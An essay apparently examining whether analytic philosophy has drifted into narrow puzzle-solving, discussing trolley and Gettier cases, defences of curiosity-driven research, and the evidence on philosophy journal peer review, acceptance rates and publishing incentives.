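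Philippa Foot introduced the first of the **trolley problems** in a 1967 paper about a practical question, abortion. The driver of a runaway tram can stay on a track where it will kill five people or steer onto one where it will kill one, and most people think it is permissible to steer. Judith Jarvis Thomson later compared this with a surgeon who could save five patients by killing a healthy person for his organs, and with a bystander who could stop the trolley by pushing a large man off a footbridge. Most people think both would be wrong, and philosophers have spent decades looking for a principle that explains the difference.

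In 2012 the legal scholar Barbara Fried argued that moral philosophers should let the trolley problem die. In trolley stories, everyone knows for certain who will die under each option. Most real choices that could harm others, such as driving to work or approving a drug, impose a small risk on people nobody can identify beforehand. A principle against killing one person to save five gives no clear guidance about these choices, and if we extend it to every action that might kill someone, it forbids nearly everything. Fried thought the stories had distracted moral philosophers from asking which risks are acceptable.

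People outside philosophy have nevertheless taken a great interest in trolley problems. Psychologists have used them since at least 2001 to study moral judgment, and an online experiment published in 2018 collected about 40 million decisions about whom a self-driving car should spare. Their interest doesn't refute Fried, because other people can adopt a problem along with its defects. Engineers who set a car's speed and following distance spread small risks over millions of journeys, which is the kind of choice she thought the stories leave out. The stories suit psychologists better, because psychologists want to know how people judge, and an artificial story can be useful for that even if nobody will ever face the situation.

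The classroom evidence about trolleys is ambiguous too. Kitcher reports that his undergraduates are very reluctant to give a verdict and search the details for loopholes. He concludes that the cases require us to imagine more than we can. In a response to his book, Williamson points out that science students have little trouble with frictionless planes. He suspects that Kitcher's students imagine the situation quite well, and hesitate because they know Kitcher will make either answer look terrible. Both explanations predict hesitation, so it can't show whether the students see the point of the cases.

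Beginners can follow **Gettier cases**, such as the story of Smith and the coins, and people around the world tend to agree that the person in such a case lacks knowledge, but it is less clear that they care. Kitcher says it is hard to see what a new answer to "What is knowledge?" would do for us. Michael Strevens, in *Philosophy as a Science and as a Humanity*, replies that epistemologists are studying a standard that seems to matter a great deal to ordinary people, because it may determine what we are entitled to assert or to count as evidence.

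That is a good defence of the question Gettier raised. It is a much weaker defence of the question about Mrs Grabit and the false birthplace, even though each step from one to the other was reasonable. Dennett's tests therefore work better on a particular question than on a whole literature. A debate can start as chess and gradually turn into chmess, and people who have followed it from the beginning will find it hard to notice the change.

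### Whether philosophers need an audience

Setiya thinks there is something philistine about demanding that philosophy be useful. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Some activities, such as music, are valuable in themselves.
2. Their value doesn't depend on meeting other needs, or on appealing to everybody.
3. Satisfying our curiosity about fundamental questions is one of these activities.
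4. So philosophers can be justified in pursuing such questions even if the answers are of no practical use.

He gives the example of a cup on a saucer. The cup is on top of the saucer, and the saucer is underneath the cup. "On top of" and "underneath" seem to be opposites. If they are two relations, it is odd that they always occur together, but if there is only one, it seems arbitrary to say that it is really "on top of" or "underneath". Bertrand Russell and Ludwig Wittgenstein worried about questions like this, which have no practical purpose.

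Kitcher replies that time is limited and some questions are more worthwhile than others. He asks how Setiya would feel if medical researchers spent fifty years doing nothing but counting daily steps and looking for correlations. Setiya accepts the trade-offs but denies that practical questions must always come first. Strevens notes that passengers on the New York subway seldom discuss the nature of knowledge, but they don't discuss the structure of DNA either.

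The argument is persuasive about the cup and saucer but much weaker as a defence of chmess, because premise 3 covers only fundamental questions, and critics say the sixth reply in a series is no longer about one. Setiya and Dennett also disagree less than they seem to. Dennett asks whether outsiders *can be made* to care, which doesn't require the answer to be useful, and Setiya explains the cup and saucer to readers of a literary magazine in a single paragraph.

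Williamson defends philosophy on more practical grounds:

1. Some research that had no foreseeable use has turned out to be very useful.
2. We can't reliably tell in advance which research this will be.
3. If researchers had needed to show that their work would be useful, much of it would never have happened.
4. So we shouldn't require philosophers to show that theirs will be.

The mathematician G. H. Hardy was proud that number theory was useless, but cryptographers later applied it. Jaakko Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* (1962) introduced a formal logic for questions such as whether someone who knows something also knows that she knows it. Economists and computer scientists now use such logics to reason about what several agents know. Peter Simons wrote a standard book on mereology, the theory of parts and wholes, and engineering companies including Rolls-Royce hired him as a consultant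 because they needed a clear way to classify components.

The history of geometry includes an even closer analogy to chmess. In the early nineteenth century, a few mathematicians replaced Euclid's postulate about parallel lines and worked out what followed. Bernhard Riemann developed a far more general theory of curved spaces in 1854, and Einstein used it in his theory of gravity in 1915. Dennett makes fun of changing one rule and exploring the consequences, but in this case it helped physicists describe the universe.

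These examples establish the first premise, and the second is plausible. But the examples are all successes, and nobody has counted the failures. As it stands, the argument would also justify research into chmess, since we can't rule out that somebody will find a use for it. A stronger version would have to show that philosophical puzzles become useful often enough to justify working on them instead of something else.

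Williamson's examples also come mostly from philosophy that produced formal tools other people could use without following the debates that led to them. Hintikka and Simons built such tools, and so did the philosophers who developed the idea of possible worlds, which linguists adopted to explain words like "can" and "might". These examples are good evidence that technical work can be valuable even if laypeople find it baffling. They are much weaker evidence for the value of a reply to a reply, which is hard to use outside its own debate.

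### Whether Kuhn's defence of narrow science applies to philosophy

Thomas Kuhn's account of science suggests a bolder defence, on which narrowness is an advantage. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn argued that scientists in a mature field normally work within a "paradigm", a shared framework that determines which questions are important, how to investigate them and what would count as an answer. Most of their work consists of solving puzzles that the framework sets, and many of these puzzles look pointless in themselves. Strevens considers whether the same could be true of philosophy. The argument would go like this:

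1. Scientists who trust their paradigm are confident that its puzzles have solutions, so they are willing to spend years on them.
2. They therefore study small parts of nature in far more detail than they otherwise would.
3. This detailed work turns up anomalies, which are persistent results that the paradigm can't explain.
4. Only anomalies can overthrow a paradigm, so scientists make revolutions possible without intending to.
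5. Analytic philosophers also work on narrow puzzles, and their counterexamples do the job of anomalies.
6. So narrowness may be good for philosophy too.

One objection to premise 5 is that most counterexamples are about trivial matters. Strevens illustrates this with water. Chemists tell us that water is H2O, but we count sea water as water and not coffee, though the two are about equally impure. We also say that water conducts electricity, though pure H2O does not. A philosopher could revise the definition to handle these cases and learn hardly anything about water. Strevens thinks the famous counterexamples are different because they are meant to settle large questions, such as whether causation is fundamentally about what would have happened otherwise. This seems true of the trumping cases, which threatened a whole family of theories, but probably not of every clause in Lehrer and Paxson's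 definition.

A deeper problem is that philosophers have no independent ground truth when they disagree about a case like Henry and the barn. An anomaly in physics doesn't depend on what physicists think. An instrument can give a reading that nobody wanted, and a rival laboratory can check it. Strevens admits that the comparison with science is embarrassing. Scientific anomalies have led to revolutions, but on the biggest questions, philosophical anomalies seem to have produced only disagreement, confusion and papers that earned people tenure.

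Philosophers sometimes get an answer they can't dispute. In 1902 Russell wrote to Frege about the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. If this set is a member of itself, then it isn't, and if it isn't, then it is. Frege's system allowed such a set, and he saw immediately that the foundation of his life's work was inconsistent. This result was as decisive as any experiment, but a contradiction shows only that some assumption is false, and philosophers can usually disagree about which one to give up. Kuhn's defence is therefore more plausible for logic and related fields than for the parts of philosophy that rely mainly on judgments about cases.

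Philosophers also lack the agreement that Kuhn's scientists have. Bright thinks they will never agree on what to say even about the simple cases, and without that agreement they can't be confident that a puzzle has a solution or recognize one when they find it. A commenter on his essay doubted that philosophers should want a paradigm, since they have to question their own methods and assumptions. If so, they can't work like Kuhn's scientists, who get on with their research because they leave such questions alone. Strevens wonders whether the most productive philosophers are the ones who accept the rules without brooding about them, but Dennett's student also accepted the rules and ended up writing about Goofmaker.

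Kuhn's defence has a further drawback even in science. Borrowing an idea from Nguyen, Strevens describes normal science as a kind of game in which people aim at proxies. When jobs are scarce, players look for the easiest way to win. Scientists may, for example, search their data until something looks significant. Other scientists can catch some of this by repeating the experiment. Philosophy has no such check on whether a puzzle was worth solving, so the philosophers who review the paper have to decide. Strevens says they find it hard to reject a technically correct submission to a middling journal, even if its question is of no interest.

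## What referees at philosophy journals select for

Editors and referees decide which philosophical puzzles get into print, so the charge that philosophy has drifted from progress depends heavily on what they reward. There is little data on this. Research on peer review covers most academic fields, but Lee and Schunn note that it has largely left out philosophy. They sent a short survey to the editors of twenty-five general philosophy journals and got seventeen replies. Most other evidence is what authors, referees and editors report from their own experience.

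### From submission to decision

The Journal of Philosophy's review procedure is typical of leading philosophy journals. Review is triple-anonymous, meaning that authors and referees don't know each other's names and the editors who judge the paper don't know the author's. Authors must therefore remove everything that could identify them. An editor may reject a paper without consulting referees, which is called a desk rejection. A journal co-editor who commented on Leiter Reports (2019) said the reasons for desk rejection ranged from a paper falling outside the journal's remit to its not advancing the debate. That journal's editors didn't tell authors these reasons, because doing so had led to angry exchanges.

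If the editor does not reject the paper outright, they look for referees. Copeland and Marin (2024) cite the editor Helen De Cruz, who described searches that took months and invitations that nobody answered. The referees recommend acceptance, rejection or revision. Under the journal Ergo's *Peer Review Policy*, an area editor makes the decision, with outside advice "when appropriate", and the managing editors normally approve it. Leading journals hardly ever accept a paper without asking for revisions, so most authors they publish have changed their papers in response to referees.

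Daily Nous' *Philosophy’s Journal Problem Captured in One Number?* (2025) reported what had happened by 1 July to the 403 papers that The Journal of Philosophy received in the first half of 2025:

| Outcome | Papers | Average days |
|---|---|---|
| Desk rejection | 192 | 17 |
| Rejection with comments | 63 | 77 |
| Invitation to revise and resubmit | 9 | 90 |
| Acceptance | 1 | 61 |
| Withdrawn or failed an initial check | 30 | not given |
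| Still in progress | 108 | not given |

The single acceptance understates how many papers will get in, because the table leaves out those submitted in 2024 but accepted in 2025. Weatherson pointed out in a comment that the journal had accepted about 90 per cent of its revised papers the year before, so most of the nine would probably get in. For March to May 2024, the journal reported average waits of 47 days for a rejection without comments, 127 for a rejection with comments and 142 for an invitation to revise. These averages understate the waits because they leave out papers still waiting.

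The best way to measure acceptance rates is to follow one year's submissions to the end, as the philosopher David Wallace did in another comment, using figures from the journal *Ethics*. It received 510 papers in 2022 and had accepted ten of them, or 2 per cent, by April 2024, when only one was still undecided. The rate was higher at the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science*, or BJPS, which had 607 submissions in 2024 and accepted 10 per cent. It took 42 days on average to reach a decision, with 13 days for a desk rejection and 71 for a rejection with reports.

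Journals in other fields seem to accept a larger share of submissions. Daily Nous' *The “Insanely Low Acceptance Rates” of Philosophy Journals* compared 2011 data on prominent philosophy journals with 2013 data on several other disciplines. About two-thirds of the philosophy journals accepted fewer than 10 per cent of submissions, while the lowest median acceptance rate among the other disciplines was over 20 per cent, in business. Both datasets were incomplete and leaned towards prestigious journals.

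In a 2016 post titled "2,000 Spaces for 10,000 Papers", the philosopher Neil Sinhababu estimated that journals had one space for every five papers. In a later post, *A Public Database of Referee Service*, he argues that the oversupply makes itself worse, because authors who urgently need a publication send out even more papers to improve their chances. Weatherson, who counted more than 250 philosophy journals in a single directory of open-access titles, thought instead that there was enough space overall but too little in the few journals that hiring and tenure committees care about.

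The phrase "referee approval" is also too narrow, because nearly half of the papers in the table never reached a referee. An author has to please an editor first, and the editor often reads the paper quickly.

### How much referees agree

If two competent referees often disagree about the same paper, its fate depends partly on which of them the editor happens to ask. Researchers measure this by comparing referees' ratings, but the raw rate of agreement can mislead. Suppose two referees each reject 80 per cent of papers at random. They will agree on 68 per cent of them by chance. The Unjournal's *Unjournal data update* gives the usual correction:

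(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two referees agree on 74 per cent of papers, their agreement corrected for chance is 0.06 / 0.32, or about 0.19, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

The largest body of evidence comes from outside philosophy. A meta-analysis by Lutz Bornmann and colleagues, quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Peer Review Is Random*, combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts and found an intraclass correlation of 0.23. This means that what referees agreed on about the papers explained only 23 per cent of the variation in their ratings. The rest came from differences between referees and from chance. Studies with more manuscripts tended to find less agreement, so the smaller studies may have overstated it.

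It isn't clear how well this carries over to philosophy. Referees might agree less there, because philosophers can't test an argument by experiment, or more, because referees for a specialized paper often know the same literature. Low agreement isn't always a fault, since an editor may deliberately choose one referee to assess the logic and another to assess the history.

High agreement wouldn't prove that referees were right. As The Unjournal notes, two evaluators may give similar scores because they share a prejudice or misread the paper in the same way. In *Can journal reviewers dependably assess rigour, significance, and originality in theoretical papers?*, Thelwall and Hołyst found no earlier study of whether referees can judge these three qualities effectively. They studied theoretical physics, where referees can at least check the calculations.

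### What a noisy score can achieve

A simple model shows how much a journal gains from imperfect referees. Suppose that the quality of submissions and the scores they receive both follow bell curves, and that the two correlate at r, which is 1 if scores track quality perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated to it. A journal accepts the top 5 per cent by score. The accepted papers' scores average 2.06 standard deviations above the mean, and their average quality is

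2.06 × r standard deviations above the mean.

If referees' judgements correlate with quality at r = 0.5, a journal that accepts 5 per cent of submissions publishes papers that are on average about 1.0 standard deviation better than the average submission. Perfect referees would double that improvement. About a quarter of the papers it accepts are among the best 5 per cent of submissions, so it rejects about three-quarters of the best papers. Roughly one in eight of the papers it accepts is worse than the average submission.

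The meta-analysis suggests that 0.5 is a reasonable guess for the correlation between a single referee's rating and a paper's quality. If 23 per cent of the variation in ratings reflects a judgment referees share, one referee's rating correlates with that judgment at √0.23, or about 0.48. Averaging the ratings of two independent referees raises this to 0.61. But the shared judgment may partly reflect a taste for fashionable topics as well as quality, in which case the correlation with quality is lower.

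So far the authors have done nothing to influence their scores. With r = 0.5 we can write

score = 0.5 × quality + 0.87 × everything else,

where both parts are in standard deviations. "Everything else" includes the luck of getting a generous referee, but authors control some of it. They can add citations to likely referees, imitate the tone of recent papers in the journal, and answer objections that don't matter.

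Suppose every author spends less time improving the argument and more on the other things that raise a paper's score. Quality falls by 0.3 and everything else rises by 0.5, so each paper's score goes up by about 0.28. The ranking of the papers stays the same, so no author gains an advantage and the journal accepts the same authors as before, but the average quality of what it publishes falls from 1.03 to 0.73. An author who hadn't made the change would have fallen behind the others. Anyone looking only at the scores would conclude that submissions had improved.

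If only some authors do this, the ranking changes too. If their efforts double the variance of everything in the score other than quality, and quality stays the same, the correlation between score and quality drops from 0.5 to 0.38 and the average quality of accepted papers drops to 0.78. In both versions, accepted papers are still better on average than papers chosen by lottery. The model shows how this kind of effort would do damage, but it doesn't measure how much of it philosophers put in.

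Real journals don't simply rank papers by score. *Does Peer Review Identify the Best Papers?*, a simulation study written with political science journals in mind, compared several ways of combining referees' opinions and found that chance played a large part under all of them. Editors could reduce its effects somewhat by desk-rejecting weak papers and using their own judgment instead of just counting referees' votes.

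### What a veto rewards

The economist Ivo Welch writes on his page *Does your paper or the draw of the referee matter more?* that when a paper has several referees, one negative view is usually enough to get it rejected. Editors with room for one paper in fifty have little reason to publish one that an expert has advised against.

A veto of this kind favours papers that nobody dislikes, because one referee's enthusiasm cannot outweigh another's rejection. Suppose 80 per cent of possible referees would find a careful, modest paper publishable, though few would be excited by it. Half would consider a bolder paper outstanding, and half would reject it. If the editor asks two referees and requires both to approve, the modest paper gets in 64 per cent of the time and the bold one 25 per cent. If the editor instead published anything that at least one of the two considered outstanding, the bold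 paper would get in 75 per cent of the time.

We should expect three traits to help a paper survive.

Referees select for narrow claims, because each separate claim gives them another chance to object. Suppose any claim has a 10 per cent chance of striking a given referee as seriously wrong. A paper that rests on two claims would then satisfy two referees 66 per cent of the time, and one that rests on six would satisfy them only 28 per cent of the time. Davies and Felappi say that bold claims are the easiest to criticize, and that authors who follow their ideas into other areas take a greater risk of rejection because they aren't experts there.

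**Referees favor papers that answer objections in advance.** A commenter on Daily Nous's report about The Journal of Philosophy said that a trained philosopher can always find something to object to. An author who has already answered the obvious objections leaves the referee less to criticize. This often improves a paper, but it also makes papers longer and their theses more cautious.

Referees favor papers that contribute to an existing debate. Editors choose referees who have published on the topic, and these referees can easily see what a paper adds to a debate they know. They find it harder to say what a paper adds if it starts a new one. Revision also favors existing debates. Davies and Felappi argue that the safest way to respond to requested changes is to do roughly what the referees suggest, which makes a novel paper more like the literature the referees have already written.

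Several commenters doubted that W. V. Quine's famous 1951 paper "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" would get published today. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran liked to think that as a referee he would have told Quine to cut the long discussion of circular definitions and keep the striking final picture of our beliefs as a web. But he added that people find it easier to engage with arguments, and to ask for more precision about them, than to engage with a new way of looking at things.

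The arithmetic shows only what a veto would favour if referees behaved as the examples assume. The rest of the evidence is testimony, and testimony about referees often conflicts. In the same discussion, one philosopher complained that referees had become much harsher once he started defending right-wing positions, and another said that the bias favoured centrist liberals and worked against the socialist left as well. Comparing the content of accepted and rejected papers would be a better test, as one commenter on the earlier Daily Nous post about acceptance rates proposed, but Davies and Felappi don't do this.

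There is some historical evidence, though it concerns schools of philosophy more than narrowness. In *Pluralism and Peer Review in Philosophy*, Katzav and Vaesen (2017) examine the history of the journal *Mind* and conclude that partisanship about how to do philosophy strongly affected what it published under two of its twentieth-century editors, G. E. Moore and Gilbert Ryle. This supports the idea that gatekeepers can steer a discipline. But Moore and Ryle were powerful editors with their own philosophical preferences, so we can't attribute the effect to anonymous referees.

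Journals also say they want the opposite of what critics accuse them of rewarding. The philosopher Neil Levy quotes *Mind*'s invitation to referees, which asks for papers of significant interest that are "not merely small contributions to an existing discussion". *The Journal of Philosophy* refuses papers that mainly comment on articles published elsewhere. It publishes short responses to its own articles from the past five years, but it won't consider replies to those responses. An exchange like the one between Carlson and Klocksiem about harm would have to move to another journal after the first response. These rules show that editors recognize the problem, but a referee who agrees with *Mind*'s policy may still find it easier to fault an ambitious paper than a small one.

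### Levy's defence of referees

Critics of peer review point to important work that journals turned down. Jason Stanley's book *Knowledge and Practical Interests* (2005) grew out of a paper that three leading journals had rejected. Stanley later noticed that the book was the fifth most cited work since 2000 in four leading journals, including those three. The philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes took this as a sign that peer review doesn't track quality well.

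Levy disagrees in *Philosophy, Bullshit, and Peer Review* (2023). His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Every philosophical argument has gaps. A charitable reader may treat a gap as harmless, and a less charitable one may treat it as fatal.
2. It is rational to read more charitably when there is evidence that the work is good, such as a respected publisher, a respected author or a long list of citations.
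3. Referees of an anonymous manuscript have hardly any of this evidence.
4. So readers can be right to admire a published work even though referees weren't wrong to reject it.

He adds that it is fairly easy to judge whether a paper is competent, but much harder to judge whether it is excellent. Leading journals can't print all the excellent papers they receive, and which ones get in is partly luck. In his view, journals still do a reasonable job, since most of the papers they reject are weaker than the ones they print. This is consistent with the selection model.

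*Neil Levy's Philosophy, Bullshit, and Peer Review* (Habgood-Coote 2025), a review of the book, distinguishes two claims in the book's argument. One is that publication and later success give us more evidence that a paper was good all along. The other is that they make the paper better, because quality depends partly on how people receive it. Either way, early success leads to more success, because a paper in a top journal gets extra credit, which attracts more readers, and then gets still more credit because so many experts have failed to refute it.

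The evidential claim is plausible, but it would be dangerous to assess referees on the assumption that acceptance and attention help make a paper good. Whatever referees chose would then tend to look like a good choice afterwards, and we would find it very hard to discover that they had chosen badly.

Habgood-Coote also thinks conservatism in philosophy journals needs more discussion. Levy doesn't claim to know whether referees are biased against innovative papers, but he expects them to be. A surprising thesis conflicts with what the referee already believes, so it needs a stronger argument. It also makes the referee read less charitably, and the paper may then seem careless or dull as well as false. Levy considers this response rational, and he may be right about individual referees. But if they all responded this way, journals would still fill with unsurprising papers, so his defence of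 referees partly supports the critics' case.

### What refereeing adds

Peer review is meant to improve papers as well as select them. Davies and Felappi quote Henry Richardson, an editor of *Ethics*, who wanted the journal to help improve even the papers it didn't publish and said this was becoming harder as submissions grew. One commenter thanked a referee whom others might have called hostile and said the hostility had "improved the article greatly". Another philosopher, commenting on Sinhababu's proposal, said the last dozen or so reports he had received were worse than a desk rejection. Researchers could measure the benefit by asking philosophers to compare the submitted and published versions of papers without knowing which was which.

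Many authors get little of this help. By July, only 72 of the 403 papers in The Journal of Philosophy's figures had received a rejection with comments or an invitation to revise.

Anonymous review also protects authors without connections. *No Peeking* contrasts *Ergo*, where neither editors nor referees know who wrote a paper, with the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, where both know. Until fairly recently, members of the Academy could choose their own reviewers. Sinhababu worries that as anonymous review breaks down, authors will do better by building relationships with the people who control invitations to publish.

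Levy suggests that perfectly anonymous review would be fairer to unknown authors but might lead journals to publish fewer bold ideas, if referees read such ideas patiently only when they come from someone famous. He says that whether this happens is partly an empirical question.

### The case for ending review before publication

Habgood-Coote divides people who want change into reformers, who would improve the journals, and revolutionaries, who would abandon anonymous review before publication. Remco Heesen and Liam Kofi Bright are revolutionaries. In *Is Peer Review a Good Idea?* (2021), they propose that researchers post papers in open archives as soon as they think the papers are ready. Other researchers would discuss the papers in public, and journal editors could still collect the ones they liked best.

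Heesen and Bright argue that this change would lead researchers to share their results sooner and spend less time refereeing papers that then start again at another journal. The effects on catching errors and sorting good papers from bad are less clear, but they find no convincing evidence that the present system does these things better. They conclude that the effects on the growth of knowledge that we can assess with reasonable confidence are either good or neutral. They wrote about science in general, and their case is stronger in fields where other people will later use a result and find out if it is wrong.

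In *Jury Theorems for Peer Review*, they and Marcus Arvan then argued that a crowd would also sort papers better. Their argument builds on a theorem the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If voters answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each has the same chance, above one half, of being right, then adding voters makes the majority more likely to be right, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. Arvan, Bright and Heesen expect public review to bring in more reviewers per paper than the two or so a journal asks.

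The assumption about competence matters a great deal:

| Number of reviewers | Majority right if each is right 60% of the time | Majority right if each is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% |

The right-hand column gives reason to doubt that crowds would help unusual work. If most philosophers underrate surprising papers, as Levy's account suggests they might, a larger crowd will underrate them more reliably.

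Public reviewers also wouldn't be independent, because they could read one another's comments and would usually know who the author was. If twenty-four people follow the first, the group is no better than one person. Not every paper would attract many reviewers, either. Levy points out that most published papers have little impact even now, and that a debate may take off only because someone prominent happened to write a reply. A system that relied on volunteers could give famous authors hundreds of reviews and graduate students none.

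Defenders can answer that journal referees share the profession's prejudices too, so a crowd only has to do better than two referees. This is a fair reply about bias, but it doesn't address the problem of papers that nobody reviews. Habgood-Coote makes the broader criticism that revolutionaries tend to judge journals by only one of their functions. Journals also tell people what to read, give authors credit, improve and preserve papers, and help non-specialists decide what to trust. Copeland and Marin are more sympathetic to public discussion and count forum-based review among the models most likely to support good norms of reviewing.

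### Changing the journals instead

Eric Schliesser, a philosopher at the University of Amsterdam, thinks low acceptance rates have turned publication into a lottery, and suggests raising them to about 30 per cent. The selection model gives a rough idea of the trade-off. With r = 0.5, moving from 5 to 30 per cent would lower the average quality of accepted papers from 1.03 to 0.58 standard deviations above the mean, but the journal would accept about 72 per cent of the very best papers at the first attempt instead of 24 per cent. Fewer good papers would then have to be resubmitted elsewhere. Hayward, in *How To Alleviate the Referee Crisis*, argues that these repeated submissions also overwork referees.

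But readers would have six times as much to read. A graduate student commenting on the proposal said that beginners need top journals in order to know what deserves their time. Another commenter feared that if publications became too common to impress anyone, hiring committees would give more weight to where candidates had studied. Sinhababu himself suggested having about three times as much journal space as there was in 2016.

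He later proposed a public database of how many papers each philosopher had refereed, so that universities could reward people for refereeing. Weatherson compared some proposals of this kind to widening a motorway, which encourages more people to drive. If every journal answered within two weeks, he argued, authors would have no reason to pick a suitable one and would send everything to *The Philosophical Review* first, then work their way down. Sinhababu replied that people who could earn credit by refereeing would write fewer papers.

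Wallace suggested that the top journals should specialize. Suppose 1,000 authors each send a paper to three general journals in turn until one accepts it, and each journal accepts 100 papers. The journals assess 2,700 submissions in total (1,000, then 900, then 800). If each journal covered a third of the subject instead, they could accept the same 300 papers after only 1,000 assessments. Another philosopher objected that his work crossed several areas and might suit none of the three journals, so specializing could make papers narrower.

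Other proposals target authors. In *The Publication Emergency*, J. David Velleman, a philosopher and journal editor, noted that graduate students now publish before finishing their PhDs, and he wanted journals to stop accepting their papers. Huemer suggested charging $25 for each submission. Davies and Felappi think this would be unfair to philosophers without a university to pay the fee, and they prefer a professional code of conduct. They also doubt that creating more journals would relieve the pressure, because committees would then expect more publications.

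Most of these reforms would change how many papers referees read or accept, but not the standards they apply. Daily Nous' *The Questions a Referee Should Ask of the Paper They're Reviewing* (2023) presents a proposal that would change those standards. Referees would say whether they expect most other experts to share their verdict, how likely the paper is to change the mind of a well-informed neutral reader, and whether it is more or less likely than the journal's other recent papers to reshape its debate. An editor could then distinguish a referee who has found a mistake from one who simply disagrees, and would have a reason to publish a paper that one referee disliked.

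## Whether publishing incentives caused the pattern

Most proposals for reforming philosophy journals assume premise 5 of the charge, that philosophers write the way they do because of what journals and universities reward.

Many academics would probably accept that publishing incentives caused the pattern. *Publish or Perish in the Era of ChatGPT* (Brewer, 2026) cites a Cambridge University Press survey in which 64 per cent of respondents agreed that academic reward systems emphasise the quantity of publications over their quality. But the respondents came from academia as a whole, and they were judging what the systems reward, not how those rewards affect people's work.

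In 2010, Kitcher complained that philosophical questions keep shrinking and "yet tinier issues are generated", until the people interested are too few or too tired to go on. Nicholas McGinnis, writing for the Rotman Institute of Philosophy, suggested that philosophers produce tiny issues because they lend themselves to publication. He recommended thinking of this as selection pressure. Two scientists later worked out in detail how such pressure could operate in their own fields.

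### Selection without cheating

*The natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) starts from Darwin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, the variation affects survival or reproduction, and offspring inherit it. Research methods seem to meet all three. Labs use different methods, methods that yield more publications help people get jobs, and students learn methods from their supervisors. Methods that produce many papers should therefore spread, even if nobody adopts them for that reason.

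To check the logic, Smaldino and McElreath simulated 100 labs that never cheat. Each lab has a certain power, which is its chance of detecting a true effect, and makes a certain effort between 1 and 100, which stands for rigour. In each round it starts a study with probability

1 − 0.2 × log₁₀(effort),

so careful labs do fewer studies. If the hypothesis is false, the lab still gets a positive result with probability

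power / (1 + (1 − power) × effort),

so careful labs make fewer mistakes. One new hypothesis in ten is true. Journals publish every positive result about a new hypothesis and no negative ones.

All the labs start with a power of 0.8 and an effort of 75. If we leave replication aside, these formulas give the following comparison with a lab of the same power that makes the minimum effort:

| | Effort 75 | Effort 1 |
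|---|---|---|
| Chance of starting a study in a round | 63% | 100% |
| Chance of a positive result if the hypothesis is false | 5% | 67% |
| New results published per 100 rounds | 8 | 68 |
| Share of those results that are false | 36% | 88% |

In Smaldino and McElreath's simulation, a careless lab publishes almost nine times as much as a careful one. Now and then a lab closes and a new one replaces it, copying a successful lab's methods with small changes. Over time, effort falls and more of the published results are false. In another version, labs also repeat one another's studies, and a lab whose result fails to replicate loses 100 times the credit it gained by publishing it. This slows the fall in effort but doesn't stop it.

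A simulation can show that such a process is possible, but not that it has happened. For evidence about real research, Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of studies in the social and behavioural sciences from 1960 to 2011. On average, the studies had only a 24 per cent chance of detecting a small effect, and this hadn't improved over the period, although methodologists had complained about it since 1962. They call this evidence persuasive but not conclusive. They suspect that some researchers choose weak methods strategically, while others are doing their best with methods that selection has favoured.

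### What would have to be true of philosophy

For the same process to explain narrow philosophy papers, at least four things would have to be true:

1. Philosophers differ in how they work. Some write narrow papers quickly, and others spend years on broad ones.
2. The narrow habit gets more papers accepted, and more papers lead to the jobs in which people train students.
3. Students pick up the habit from their teachers.
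4. The habit is worse for philosophy than the alternatives.

Condition 1 is obviously true, and condition 3 is plausible. Gettier, for example, may well have picked up the use of imaginary cases from Malcolm.

There is less evidence for condition 2. The survey LaCroix analysed links publications with permanent academic jobs, but it doesn't show whether the papers were narrow. The most successful programmes often had modest publication averages, so famous supervisors may spread habits more than productive supervisors do.

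Condition 4 is the hardest to establish. The careless labs in the simulation publish false results, but a narrow philosophy paper may be entirely correct. Saunders and Champawat's raffle example, for instance, seems to refute Clark's definition of knowledge. If philosophy lost anything, it was a better paper they might have written instead, and we have no way to count unwritten papers.

A refutation also harms a philosopher far less than a failed replication harms a simulated lab, and it may even help, because it cites the philosopher's work. Smaldino and McElreath mention in a footnote that scientists can gain citations when others correct them. Such citations would favour bold definitions that invite refutation, whereas a referee's veto seems to favour cautious ones, so we can't easily predict which habit would spread.

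Selection also takes time, because it works by replacing one generation of researchers with another. The first four replies to Gettier appeared within 22 months, so selection could at most explain why *Analysis* already had contributors who liked writing such papers.

### The timing objection

Philosophers proposed the main repairs to the definition of knowledge between 1963 and 1981. If they were under less pressure to publish then, and referees had less influence, these repairs, which are the critics' favourite example, came too early for publishing incentives to explain them.

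Some evidence suggests that Gettier's generation faced less pressure to publish. In Leiter Reports' *In Memoriam* (2021), Brian Leiter writes that philosophers of that generation could make a career out of their colleagues' high regard without publishing much, and he mentions Rogers Albritton, who taught at Harvard and UCLA, and Thompson Clarke at Berkeley. Gettier himself published two papers and a review, all in the 1960s, and UMass Amherst made him a full professor in 1972, according to the university's *In Memoriam*.

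Editors also had a great deal of personal control. Ryle took over *Mind* in 1947, and his successor, D. W. Hamlyn, recalled him saying that he tended not to accept papers on the history of philosophy unless they were about the Greeks. Weatherson's *A History of Philosophy Journals, Volume 1* used a computer to sort about 32,000 articles from twelve journals into 90 topics, based on which words tend to occur together. Consistent with Hamlyn's recollection, its section *4.4 History* reports that the share of *Mind* devoted to the history of philosophy "falls off a cliff" at around the time Ryle took over. Hamlyn thought Ryle's policy odd, but that share didn't recover when Hamlyn became editor in 1971.

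Other editors seem to have had similar effects. *4.5 Logic and Mathematics* describes how work on logic almost disappeared from *Mind* under Hamlyn and returned quickly once he left. Weatherson also points out that two American journals, *Noûs* and *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*, published more epistemology after Ernest Sosa became editor of both. But he found little sign that Moore, who edited *Mind* before Ryle, had steered it towards his own kind of philosophy, though Katzav and Vaesen thought partisanship had strongly affected the journal under both Moore and Ryle.

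This counts against blaming anonymous referees for the early Gettier papers. Other gatekeepers could still be responsible, since an author can write to please one powerful editor as easily as two referees.

The history of the Gettier debate is less clear-cut. In his *Introduction*, Weatherson says the debate didn't really get going until a decade or more after 1963. By then the expansion of American universities had slowed and academic jobs were much scarcer, so most of the literature may have been written under more pressure to publish than the first replies were.

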